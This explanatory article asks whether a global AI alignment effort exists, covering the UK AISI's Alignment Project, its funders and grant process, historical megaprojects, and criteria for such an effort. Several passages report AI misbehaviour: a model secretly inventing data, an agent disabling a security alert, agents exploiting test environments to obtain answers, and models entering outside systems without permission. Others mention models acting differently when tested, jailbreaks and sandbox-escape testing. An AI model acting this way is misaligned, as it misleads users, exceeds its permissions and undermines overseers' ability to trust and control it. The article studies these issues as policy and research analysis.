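# Has a global effort to solve AI alignment been launched, and what would count as one?

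## What AI alignment is and who works on it

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, even when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. The term also refers to the field of research on this problem. Many alignment researchers work for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others work at universities or independent organisations such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research, and some governments have run their own institutes since 2023. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests advanced models and funds alignment research by others.

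The AI Security Institute (AISI) makes its grants through the Alignment Project, which it advertises as "a global fund". Other sponsors describe their programmes in similar terms. Whether this activity amounts to a global effort to solve alignment depends partly on what counts as alignment, because much of what governments and companies call AI safety is not alignment work.

A system can be misaligned without malfunctioning in the ordinary sense. OpenAI has described a case from its own audits in which a model made up substitute data without telling the user, who presumably wanted work based on real figures (summarised in Japanese in Head Topics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説*). In another case, inside OpenAI, a user told an AI agent (a model that acts on a computer as well as answering questions) not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. The agent applied the instruction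 to monitoring notifications as well and disabled a security alert, which nobody had asked for, although the instruction could be read to allow it. OpenAI found the invented data by setting other AI agents to provoke bad behaviour, so that case shows that such things happen but not how often they happen in normal use.

Both failures are easy to recognise once someone looks. For example, a person who can check the figures will catch the invented ones. The last clause of the definition is harder, because a person who cannot follow the system's work has to trust it or trust another machine to check it.

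Some failures in 2026 went well beyond bad data. In July, according to The Indian Express, OpenAI disclosed that two experimental agents had exploited weaknesses in their test environment and retrieved the test's answers from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had reached the internet and entered real organisations' systems without permission.

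### Alignment research, evaluation and regulation

Alignment research aims to produce methods. The AI Security Institute (AISI) sets out two questions for applicants in *Our priority research areas*: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. For the model that invented data, work on the first question might produce a monitor that catches the invention before the user relies on it, while work on the second might produce a training method that removes the tendency to invent data. AISI invites proposals from many disciplines, both purely theoretical and experimental.

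Evaluation means testing a particular model to find out what it can do and how it behaves. AISI's testers remove many of the restrictions on the public version of a model and then set it long, complicated tasks, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. They report their findings to the developer. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes an AISI report on two years of tests. Between model generations, the time AISI staff needed to find a "universal jailbreak" (a general way round a model's safety rules) rose from minutes to several hours. Every system tested still had some way round its protections.

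That is a real improvement, but mostly in resistance to misuse by people. It is weak evidence of what a model will do when nobody is attacking it. Tests of that behaviour can also mislead, because, as OpenAI acknowledges, models more often recognise that they are being tested as they improve, and may behave differently when they do. In a November 2026 paper, Anthropic criticised the common practice of sending a model one harmful request and counting refusals, since a model can refuse at first and comply later in a conversation. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes the paper alongside the developers' own testing.

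Regulation means setting and enforcing binding rules. The European Union passed an AI law in 2024; the UK has no single equivalent, and the findings of its AI Security Institute (AISI) are not binding, as Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* notes. AISI cannot approve or ban a model, and it can test models before release only because developers have agreed to it. In September 2026, AISI disclosed that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to one new model, Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports this limit and AISI's later access to other companies' latest models. AISI also does not want a regulator's powers, at least for now. It wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

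Campaigners in the United States want such a mandate. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups wrote to US Senate leaders asking for safety standards that the government would set and enforce, and for compulsory independent audits. They argue that under voluntary transparency, companies disclose only what they choose to.

These activities support one another. Researchers need tests to know whether a method works, and regulators need them to know whether a company has complied. But a country can spend heavily on evaluation, or sign an agreement on reporting incidents, without paying for any work on how to build an aligned system. A law could also require proof of alignment, but nobody yet knows how to provide it.

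### Safety work inside a frontier developer

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes in some detail what the company's safety staff do. A model needs a safety review to move from research to use by OpenAI's employees, and another before release to outsiders. During research, the company trains and tests the model in sandboxes, closed computing environments with no live internet connection. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to break out of these sandboxes so that staff can find weaknesses. Monitoring systems check the model's actions and written reasoning. This works better when a model that intends to cheat writes that intention down, so staff also study what makes models more or less likely to do so.

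Much of this safety work is containment. OpenAI says it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so it relies on security instead. A large safety department is therefore weak evidence that a company is close to solving alignment, since some of its staff are there because the problem remains unsolved.

The company sets the priorities. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about risk, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. In a lawsuit that ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. That is one side's allegation, and OpenAI can point to training runs it has paused and a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it has held back.

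OpenAI also chooses what it publishes. Only some of the articles listed under its *Safety* heading in late 2026 are alignment research. The list includes a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, protections for teenage users, an update on violence prevention and the launch of a cybersecurity product. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, is more relevant. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable; the aviation and nuclear industries use them. OpenAI now thinks developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but it treats a full safety case as an aspiration.

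Safety researchers inside a developer can study a model at every stage of its development, which most outsiders cannot do. Members of the public can question the finished product, but employees can also compare checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) to see when a behaviour first appeared, search the training data for what might have encouraged it, and read records of what the model did when staff used it. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to share some of this material with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

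Apollo's team of six will spend four months checking four claims: that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that hard testing does not elicit such subversion, that the models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Apollo needs access beyond the released product to settle any of these claims. It needs the checkpoints and training data to examine the claim about training, and OpenAI's own logs to examine the claim about internal use.

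Apollo's access still has limits. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he said evaluators would have the same access as employees. An international research programme could hire alignment researchers anywhere, but they would need permission from a handful of companies to run some of the most important experiments.

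### Who has a reason to pay

Alignment is arguably what economists call a public good, something that people can benefit from without paying for it and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Street lighting is the usual example. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods. Once a developer publishes a method for building aligned systems, its rivals can use it too, and most of the harm the method prevents would have fallen on people other than the developer.

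Suppose a method costs £100 million to develop and would prevent £1 billion of expected harm. It is well worth developing, but a developer that would bear only 5 per cent of that harm would save itself just £50 million, so it does not fund the method. In general, a method that costs *C* and is worth *B* to everybody together is worth developing whenever *B* > *C*, but a developer that captures a share *s* of the benefit will pay only when *sB* > *C*. Five developers in the same position could split the bill at £20 million each and all come out ahead. Each would gain more if the other four paid, so they might need an outside body to organise the split.

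Competition makes the problem worse, because safety work takes time as well as money. OpenAI says its new requirements slow the release of its models. According to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company would delay the next stage in developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. A rival that does not also delay gains six weeks on Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, described the race between companies to build self-improving superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) as "gambling with our lives".

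Some funders of alignment research reason similarly. When AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, called alignment one of the most "under-resourced challenges of our time" (Tech.eu, *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI*, 2025). The British government described expanding the field as a "shared international responsibility" (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Both were seeking money from partners at the time, so one would expect them to stress the shortage.

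Developers still have good commercial reasons to work on alignment. They sell their models, and customers do not want a model that invents data. A company whose agents break into other people's computers also risks lawsuits, and developers have reason to fear a single disaster that turns the public against the whole industry. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* makes this last point with the example of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979, and predicts that alignment research will benefit industry as well as the public. Developers can also keep a method secret and so capture more of its value than the simple model allows. They already employ safety staff and delay products, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are among the backers of the Alignment Project.

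The public-good argument is false if it claims that no company pays for alignment, but it still applies to which problems get funded. Commercial pressure works best on failures that customers can see in products on sale today. It is weaker where the failure is hidden, where the victims are not customers, or where the problem will arise only in systems that do not exist yet. Secrecy does not solve this, since a method that one company keeps to itself does not improve anyone else's models. The Three Mile Island example also partly supports the public-good argument, because if one careless developer can ruin the whole industry's reputation, then part of the benefit of each company's caution goes to its competitors.

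Ordinary product development will pay for a large part of alignment if the techniques that make present models reliable also work on far more capable ones. But OpenAI itself thinks the grounds for trusting one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

### The state of the science in late 2026

AISI gave its judgement on that question in a letter to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, which the government published on 30 November 2026. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" that the techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, quotes both passages.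 Burnham cited the letter the same day when he called for a G20 agreement on AI in 2027.

In their best-known sentence, the directors say they believe that AI may outgrow people's capacity to supervise and control it if development continues as it is now, but that they "remain highly uncertain" about this. In the passages that Reuters quotes, they attach no such caveat to their verdict that no reliable evidence shows existing techniques will work on future systems. Those techniques may still work, but nobody can test them on systems that haven't been built yet.

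Others with less reason to talk up the problem have reached much the same view. OpenAI has admitted that it cannot rely on alignment alone. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave a blunter personal opinion of his own employer's work in September. In a post quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, he wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to have one.

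The letter also discussed timing. Companies already use their models to help build the next ones, and AISI's directors think that "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement, has come much closer in recent months. They also warned, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, that signs of this process might appear only after it had begun. If they are right, a government that waits for clear evidence before paying for alignment research may leave researchers very little time.

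## What would count as a global alignment effort

Forecasters have tried to define a very large alignment project so that prediction questions about one can be settled. Isaac King, a user of Manifold, where people bet play money on future events, posted the question *Will a very large-scale AI alignment project be funded before 2025?* He set a minimum of $10 billion in funding and required a focus on alignment over capabilities (research that makes AI systems more powerful). A project could pursue both if it was seriously committed to alignment, and money that arrived gradually would count towards the total.

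King's rules refer to "all three criteria" but list only those two. He used the same phrase in a companion question that also lists two, so "three" may be a copying error, or the third criterion may be the deadline in the title. Traders put the chance of such a project at 16 per cent at the end of November 2024 and 9 per cent in mid-December. Manifold also showed a government-backed variant at 9 per cent in mid-December, down from 12. Nobody announced a $10 billion alignment project by the end of that year, so both questions presumably resolved NO. Only about twenty people had traded on the main question, so its percentages are weak evidence of expert opinion.

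King lowered the threshold to $3 billion in the companion question, Manifold's *Will a large-scale, Eliezer-Yudkowsky-approved AI alignment project be funded before 2025?*, but added a judge. Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, had to regard the project as at least a noble effort. One commenter called $3 billion absurdly high, since the question would still resolve NO if somebody gave Yudkowsky $1 billion to solve alignment. Another thought that OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in 2023 and dissolved the next year, might already have passed, because OpenAI was worth $22 billion and had promised the team 20 per cent of its compute. That calculation is wrong because a company's valuation is not its spending on computing. But the commenter had raised a real difficulty, since much of what an alignment project needs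 never appears in a budget as cash.

The security researcher Nicholas Carlini published about thirty questions in *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024) because he found people's opinions on AI confident but too vague to refute. One of them became Manifold's *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"*. The threshold is again $10 billion, this time for a single government project with any AI-related goal, including safety. Nationalising an AI company worth more than that would count, as would forcing several smaller ones to merge. Carlini ruled out "a collection of small grants to various labs", such as the US National Science Foundation sharing $10 billion among academics to study whatever they liked.

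In April 2026, Manifold traders put the chance of a project like this at 42 per cent by 2027 and 77 per cent by 2030. On a separate question in December 2024, they gave a 29 per cent chance that an alignment "megaproject" costing over $10 billion would start work before 2030. The gap may mean little, because the estimates were made more than a year apart and the Carlini market had only seven traders. But it is consistent with the idea that a government is more likely to spend $10 billion on AI than on alignment.

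Anthony (2020), a user of the forecasting site Metaculus, asked *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at all intellectual work. The median forecast was May 2028 as of December 2024, November 2027 about a year later and February 2028 as of October 2026. The October 2026 forecast, from 91 people, put a quarter of the probability before 10 July 2026, a date that had already passed. Some forecasters had presumably not updated their answers, unless they believed that a secret project was under way.

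A government could launch an AGI project without paying for any alignment research. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, list three features that they think capture what people mean by the phrase: the US government starts the project, the project pools private companies' AI resources, and its spending on compute reaches a share of the economy similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at their peaks. They estimate that such a project could train a model by the end of 2027 with about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The paper is about how fast AI could grow, and none of the three features involves alignment.

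### Four large projects for comparison

People who propose a big alignment project tend to name it after an older one. *Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment*, a short proposal on a forum for effective altruists, describes an institute with hundreds to thousands of full-time researchers and engineers, computing resources to match the leading companies, and pay high enough to draw capabilities researchers away from those companies. A reader liked the idea but questioned the name, because the Manhattan Project is so closely tied to weapons. Peaceful alternatives include the European particle-physics laboratory CERN and the Human Genome Project, which read the full sequence of human DNA.

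| Project | Cost in today's dollars | Staff | Paying states | Who directed it | From proposal to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About $24 billion | About 125,000 at the peak | Almost entirely the United States; Britain and Canada contributed staff | US Army | About 3 years (1939–1942) |
| Apollo | Roughly $200–300 billion, depending on the price index | About 400,000 at the peak, including contractors | 1 | NASA | Months (1961) |
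| CERN | Roughly $1.5 billion a year | About 2,600 employees now, plus more than 10,000 visiting researchers | 12 at the start, 25 now | A council of member states | Nearly 5 years (1949–1954) |
| Human Genome Project | About $6 billion | More than 2,800 researchers over its life | 6, with a charity paying much of Britain's share | US National Institutes of Health and Department of Energy, with partners abroad | About 5 years (1985–1990) |

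The figures are rounded, and the dates in the last column involve some judgement. Each range starts with a prominent early proposal and ends when an organisation with money took charge. The Manhattan Project's range runs from Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt to the army's takeover; Apollo's runs from Kennedy's request to Congress for a Moon landing to the larger budget NASA received the same summer.

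The cost column depends even more on method. The $24 billion figure comes from the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* and is the government's original spending adjusted for inflation. Berg and Ho instead measure spending as a share of American GDP. The Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent at its peak, which would now be about $122 billion in one year. NASA took around 0.8 per cent at the height of Apollo, equivalent to $244 billion. So someone who calls for a "Manhattan Project for alignment" could mean $24 billion over several years or five times as much in a single year, and often doesn't specify which.

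Only CERN is fully multinational, because its member states fund and govern it together. The Human Genome Project comes close. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, Japan, France, Germany and China divided up the sequencing, although American agencies led the work and paid for most of it. British and Canadian scientists made important contributions to the Manhattan Project, but an American general ran it. Apollo was a national project meant to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon.

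The Manhattan Project and Apollo, each controlled by one government, began faster than the two projects that several governments shared. Four hand-picked cases can't establish a rule, and the Manhattan Project and Apollo were also driven by a war and a space race. Still, if an international alignment effort were proposed at the end of 2026 and took as long to set up as CERN did, it would begin work in late 2031.

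The biggest difference between alignment and most of these projects is that alignment has no recognisable finish. Apollo's engineers knew they had succeeded when astronauts walked on the Moon and came home. The Manhattan Project successfully tested a bomb in July 1945. The Human Genome Project had about three billion chemical letters to read, and although its leaders declared it complete in 2003 with about 8 per cent missing, it was clear how much was left. CERN is a permanent institution with no finish of its own, but its experiments do settle questions, such as whether the Higgs boson exists, which they settled in 2012.

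No comparable observation would establish that alignment was solved. A model can behave well in every test because it is aligned, because the tests missed the problem, or because it recognised that it was being tested. The evidence also might not apply to a more capable model. Attempts to define success tend to produce criteria that nobody could measure. Manifold's *If a huge alignment effort is part of the reason for AI*, for example, counts the future as a success only if humanity obtains at least a fifth of the greatest value within its reach.

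Whether even the Manhattan Project succeeded depends on the deadline one chooses. In the discussion below *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, a post on an AI safety forum, one commenter argues that the project failed because the scientists wanted a weapon before the war in Europe ended. Another replies that the aim was to build one before Germany or its allies did, in which case it succeeded. An alignment effort would also have a deadline, since a correct method would be too late if somebody had already built an uncontrollable system.

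A second difference raised in the same discussion is how much scientists knew at the start. According to the first commenter, scientists lacked two numbers for a uranium bomb: how much uranium-235 (the rare form that can sustain an explosion) it would need, and how fast a plant could separate that form from ordinary uranium. Dividing the amount by the rate would give the time required. The theory was solid enough for the army to drop the uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first testing that design. The post's author thinks that alignment has no such roadmap, and doubts that even forty highly motivated leading scientists with ample money could solve it within a few years. More money would help less if nobody knew what to build. But an effort could aim to find the roadmap, so the lack of one suggests slow progress but doesn't rule out that an effort has begun.

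Alignment also differs from Apollo and the Manhattan Project in that governments led those technologies, whereas private companies lead advanced AI. *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, reports that participants in a forecasting exercise saw the advantages of government leadership but doubted that a large project under direct government control was feasible, because companies lead the field.

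### The five tests

The five tests below cover purpose, scale, participation, coordination and launch, because an effort can pass some and fail others, as a large alignment effort within one country would. The thresholds were chosen for this reference, and no government or research body has adopted them. To count on the loose or strict reading, an effort has to pass every test in that column.

| Test | Loose reading | Strict reading |
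|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Alignment research is the main aim | The same |
| Scale | $1 billion committed | $10 billion committed |
| Participation | At least three governments contribute money, staff or compute | The contributors include the United States and China |
| Coordination | A shared agenda and a body that allocates work | One directing organisation |
| Launch | Money committed and research begun | The same |

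The **purpose** test is harder to pass than King's rule, which allows a dual focus. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) analyses a scenario in which the US government takes over the development of AGI. The first priority it recommends for such a project is to keep assessing whether alignment work is on track. King might accept that as a serious commitment, but the project would fail the purpose test because its main aim would still be to build AGI.

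A project that trained models only for alignment experiments would count, since researchers may need powerful systems to learn how to align them. A project to build AGI would not, because unlike an alignment project, it has a reason to keep building more capable models when alignment falls behind. Programmes that only test finished models or write rules for them do not count either, however valuable their work.

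**Scale.** Manifold's *How to spend 100x more on safety*, a set of notes by a funder, estimates spending on AI safety at roughly $100–500 million a year, compared with hundreds of billions on AI as a whole. These are order-of-magnitude estimates and cover more than alignment. If they are right, $1 billion would equal two to ten years of the field's current spending, which seems about the minimum for a new global effort. The strict threshold of $10 billion would equal 20 to 100 years of spending. That is more than the Human Genome Project cost and less than the Manhattan Project did, and it is similar to the notes' figure for what non-profit organisations spend on climate change each year.

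Both thresholds apply to an effort's lifetime total, as in King's question. Donated compute counts at the price researchers would otherwise have paid for it, which avoids the mistake about OpenAI's valuation.

**Participation.** The minimum is three governments, since two suggest only a bilateral deal. This is a very low bar, which the Manhattan Project would meet because Britain and Canada took part. The strict reading also requires the United States and China to take part, because most frontier developers are based in one or the other. A weakness of both readings is that they set no minimum contribution. China joined the Human Genome Project in 1999 and took on about 1 per cent of the sequence, which would count here as much as the American share.

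**Coordination.** On the loose reading, somebody has to decide which problems need work and make sure different teams take them on. The strict reading requires a single organisation with authority over the research, as CERN has over its accelerators. That organisation could still back competing methods. The Manhattan Project's managers pursued several ways of enriching uranium at once because they did not know which would be quickest.

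**Launch.** An announcement does not count as a launch until somebody has committed the money and research has begun. Governments often announce money before their legislatures approve it, and companies can promise compute that researchers never receive. Secrecy can also make a launch hard to confirm. Manifold's market *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* has conditions that include a trillion-dollar computing cluster and work mainly in national security, and a trader complained that any NO resolution would be controversial because such projects tend to be secret. One country could also run a secret alignment programme, but a programme shared by several governments would be much harder to hide, and those governments would have little reason to hide results that everybody needed.

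As a rough check on the middle three tests, none of the four historical projects passes all three on the strict reading. Apollo passes on scale and coordination but fails on participation. The Manhattan Project and CERN meet the strict thresholds for scale (CERN after about seven years' spending) and coordination, but only the loose one for participation, since neither the United States nor China is a CERN member. The Human Genome Project included both countries and so meets the strict threshold for participation, but it misses the strict thresholds for scale and coordination because it cost less than $10 billion and had no single director.

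One project outside the table meets the strict reading, which shows that such an effort is possible. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, has seven members, including the United States, China, Russia and the European Union. One organisation directs it, and it will cost well over $20 billion. Its slow progress is discouraging, however. Reagan and Gorbachev backed the idea in 1985, the members signed their agreement in 2006, and the reactor has still not run.

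### Whether money is a good measure

A dollar threshold measures scale consistently only if a billion dollars buys about the same amount of research at any time. That would be less true if AI systems did part of the research. Suppose a programme budgets $700 million for researchers and $300 million for experimental compute. If AI systems can do half of the researchers' work at a tenth of the price, the $700 million falls to $385 million, with $350 million for the remaining researchers and $35 million for the AI systems. The programme would then cost $685 million and fail the loose test on scale, despite doing the same research.

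Checking the machines' work would reduce the saving. Let *L* be the cost of doing all the research with people, *K* the cost of compute for experiments and *a* the share of the work that AI systems take over. Let *c* be what the machines cost and *v* what it costs to check them, both as a fraction of what people would have cost for the same work. The total is then

*K* + *L*(1 − *a* + *a*(*c* + *v*)),

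and the programme saves money only if *c* + *v* is less than 1. In the example *c* is 0.1, so if checking costs nine-tenths as much as doing the work by hand, the saving disappears. In many fields checking is cheap. In alignment it may not be, because the hard cases are precisely those in which people cannot easily tell whether a system's work is sound.

The threshold can also be too easy to meet. Compute for frontier models is so expensive that a programme could pass $1 billion with a small staff and a few large training runs. The Foundation for American Innovation gives $200 million as an upper estimate for training GPT-4. Any fixed sum also becomes a smaller share of AI spending as that spending grows. One trader on the Carlini question said of its threshold, "oh wow 10B is nothing". That is roughly true compared with the companies' budgets, but the sum is large compared with what anyone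 has spent on alignment.

Money is a useful measure of how seriously funders take the problem, since they give up other uses for it, but a poor measure of how much research gets done. An effort that falls a little short of $1 billion but has hundreds of researchers and plenty of compute deserves a closer look before anyone dismisses it. The most obvious thing to check is how many people work full-time on alignment.

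### An effort without China or the leading companies

Alignment research could succeed without China's participation, and Chinese developers could then use any methods other countries published. This is why the loose reading does not require any particular country to take part.

Finding a method doesn't guarantee that everyone will use it, though. An aligned model might be slower to train or less useful for some purposes, and a developer in a race may not accept those disadvantages. Governments that helped to set the research agenda would probably find it easier to trust the results, require their companies to apply them, and check whether others were doing the same. The strict reading therefore better describes an effort that could solve the problem in practice, although these points don't show that the research itself needs China.

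The strict reading also has drawbacks. Some alignment methods make models more useful, so rivals have a reason not to share these methods. Negotiations also take longer with more parties. A smaller group might produce results years sooner and invite others afterwards. CERN grew this way, from 12 members to 25.

The absence of the leading companies would do more direct damage, because some experiments require internal material that only a developer has, as Apollo Research's work at OpenAI illustrates. Three governments could contribute $1 billion, agree on an agenda and begin work without such material, and their effort would pass all five tests on the loose reading. But their researchers would be studying older or smaller models and hoping that the findings carried over to the most advanced ones.

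Governments could train large models of their own. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the US government should pay for training runs that have no obvious commercial value, because companies tend not to explore those possibilities. That would give public researchers full access to at least some advanced models. It would also be expensive, and a government that trains frontier models for research could also use them for other purposes.

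The participation of frontier developers is better treated as a condition of success than as a sixth test of whether a global effort exists. Companies can already take part in an effort without changing its character, and requiring them to do so would give a handful of them a veto over whether a global effort exists. An effort can have begun and still lack the access to run the experiments it most needs.

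### Many teams as one effort

Carlini sensibly excluded small grants, since he wanted to know whether governments would build something like the Manhattan Project, but the same rule would exclude too much if applied to alignment. The Human Genome Project consisted largely of grants to separate laboratories. It was still one effort because the laboratories divided the genome among themselves, worked to common standards and, from 1996, agreed to release their data within a day or so. If one laboratory had duplicated another's region, people would have noticed the wasted money.

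The Alignment Project is a less clear case. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries for the first round and chose 60 grantees. Each team runs its own project, but AISI decides where several sponsors' money goes. OpenAI, for example, says in *Advancing independent research AI alignment* that its money funds more projects from AISI's existing pool and doesn't influence how AISI selects them.

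But a funding body can choose good proposals without coordinating anything. If it ranks 800 applications by quality and funds the best 60, it may end up with ten teams on a fashionable problem and none on an important one. Under the loose test, coordination means noticing that gap and finding someone to fill it, perhaps by publishing a list of priorities and reserving money for the neglected ones. It also means teams learn about each other's failures, which researchers seldom publish.

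Alignment research is harder to divide up than genome sequencing because it has no map with numbered regions. *Manhattan project for aligned AI* expresses doubt about how far researchers can speed up conceptual work by doing it in parallel. A new idea in one area can also make the work in several others pointless. This counts against rigid central planning, because the planners would be guessing too. The Manhattan Project's managers tried several ways of enriching uranium but neglected the centrifuge, which later became the standard method. One commenter thinks a better choice might have saved a year, but that nobody could reasonably have known this at the time.

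Independent teams with different ideas are an advantage while nobody knows which approach will work, and an effort that funds them can still count as a global alignment effort. But it needs a body with an overall view that can move money when the evidence changes. If two teams in different countries discovered they were doing the same experiment, that body should be able to tell one to stop, or have a good reason for letting both continue.

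## The Alignment Project led by the United Kingdom

The Alignment Project is probably the closest thing to a global alignment effort as of late 2026. AISI leads it, and its backers include the governments of Britain, Canada and Australia as well as several leading AI companies. It opened on 30 July 2025 with a little over £15 million for research. On 20 February 2026, as an AI summit in India ended, British ministers announced that the total had reached £27 million (about $36 million) and that AISI had awarded its first grants, to 60 projects.

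### Who pays for it

Official announcements give amounts for only three contributions. The largest is £5.6 million from OpenAI, which ministers announced in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, offered up to £5 million in computing credits. The Government of Canada (2025) promised CAN$1 million, about £550,000, through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity. Anthropic is also providing compute, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

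| Type | Backer | Amount announced |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and public bodies | UK: AISI, UK Research and Innovation, Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | No breakdown |
| | Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute, with CIFAR | CAN$1 million |
| | Australia: AI Safety Institute | None given |
| Companies | OpenAI | £5.6 million |
| | AWS | Up to £5 million in cloud credits |
| | Anthropic | Compute, amount not given |
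| | Microsoft | None given |
| Foundations and investors | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy | None given |

About £16 million of the £27 million has no named funder if the total includes the AWS credits, and nearly £21 million if it excludes them. The British government presumably supplies a good part of this, but outsiders can't tell how much the fund depends on companies. That dependence grew in February, when OpenAI alone supplied nearly half of the £12 million that arrived. Google DeepMind is not a backer, although one of its research scientists advises the project.

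*CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) lists the four projects that Canada's money supports, all led by researchers at Canadian universities. Each receives CAN$165,000 (about £90,000) for one year and may get a second year. Funding all four for two years at that rate would cost CAN$1.32 million, more than Canada promised, so some grants may end after a year. CIFAR also counts the four among the sixteen projects in the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme, so anyone who estimates world spending by adding up national programmes could easily count them twice.

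The fund is large for its field. It opened with about $20 million, while Open Philanthropy, then the field's biggest charitable funder, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, by Transformer's count. But ARIA, one of the fund's backers, had already put £59 million into a separate programme called Safeguarded AI.

### How AISI chooses and supervises projects

Researchers anywhere in the world could apply, whether they worked at a university, a company, a non-profit or independently, provided they passed financial and legal checks. They had six weeks to apply, and the timetable in UK AISI's *How to apply* then allowed one week to sift the first-stage applications.

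Applicants worked from a research agenda that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had arranged by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most experimental, so an economist could turn straight to the questions for economists. AISI warned that longer sections weren't necessarily more important, since length mostly reflected what its staff and collaborators had already worked on. It also welcomed good proposals on problems that the agenda left out. This approach is a sensible way to attract people who are new to alignment, but it is less useful for dividing up the work because the agenda doesn't rank the gaps.

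Proposals had to meet five criteria: relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use, and whether the team seemed likely to deliver. AISI assigned each shortlisted applicant a "research sponsor", an expert who spent three or four weeks helping improve the plan and budget. Sponsors took no part in the final assessment, so that they could not argue for proposals they had helped write. A separate panel reviewed the full applications, and a selection board decided. Each funder could also score applications by its own criteria and attach its own terms to its grants.

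Grants normally range from £50,000 to £1 million. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), UK AISI recommended four to six months for projects it paid for directly and six to 24 months for projects in general. Four months is very short for academic research. At a webinar, one applicant pointed out that starting within two weeks of signing would leave no time to hire, and AISI replied that teams could include recruitment in their timetables.

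AISI pays recipients monthly in arrears, once they have reported on agreed milestones, though it allows a single advance payment in exceptional cases. Paying in arrears protects public money but must be awkward for a small team with no savings. AISI also does not fund training and development, because it expects teams to have the necessary skills already. This seems to conflict with the aim of expanding the field, which the government stressed at the launch.

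Companies can receive venture capital instead of a grant, but the investors may restrict what they publish. Grants may also come with limits on publication, which AISI says it will settle case by case. These limits matter if alignment is a public good. The terms offer some protection, because although a recipient owns what it invents, the Alignment Project gets a free worldwide licence to use the invention and can pass that licence on to others.

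After the award, supervision typically includes a monthly call with the research sponsor, who also gives feedback on ideas. At the end, each team submits a report, which AISI checks against the agreed outcomes. If a team can't finish, the funders may end the grant or ask for some of the money back.

Seven outside experts advise on the fund's overall direction:

- Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal
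- Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at the University of California, Berkeley
- Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University
- Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University
- Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research
- Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind
- Marcelo Mattar, a psychologist at New York University

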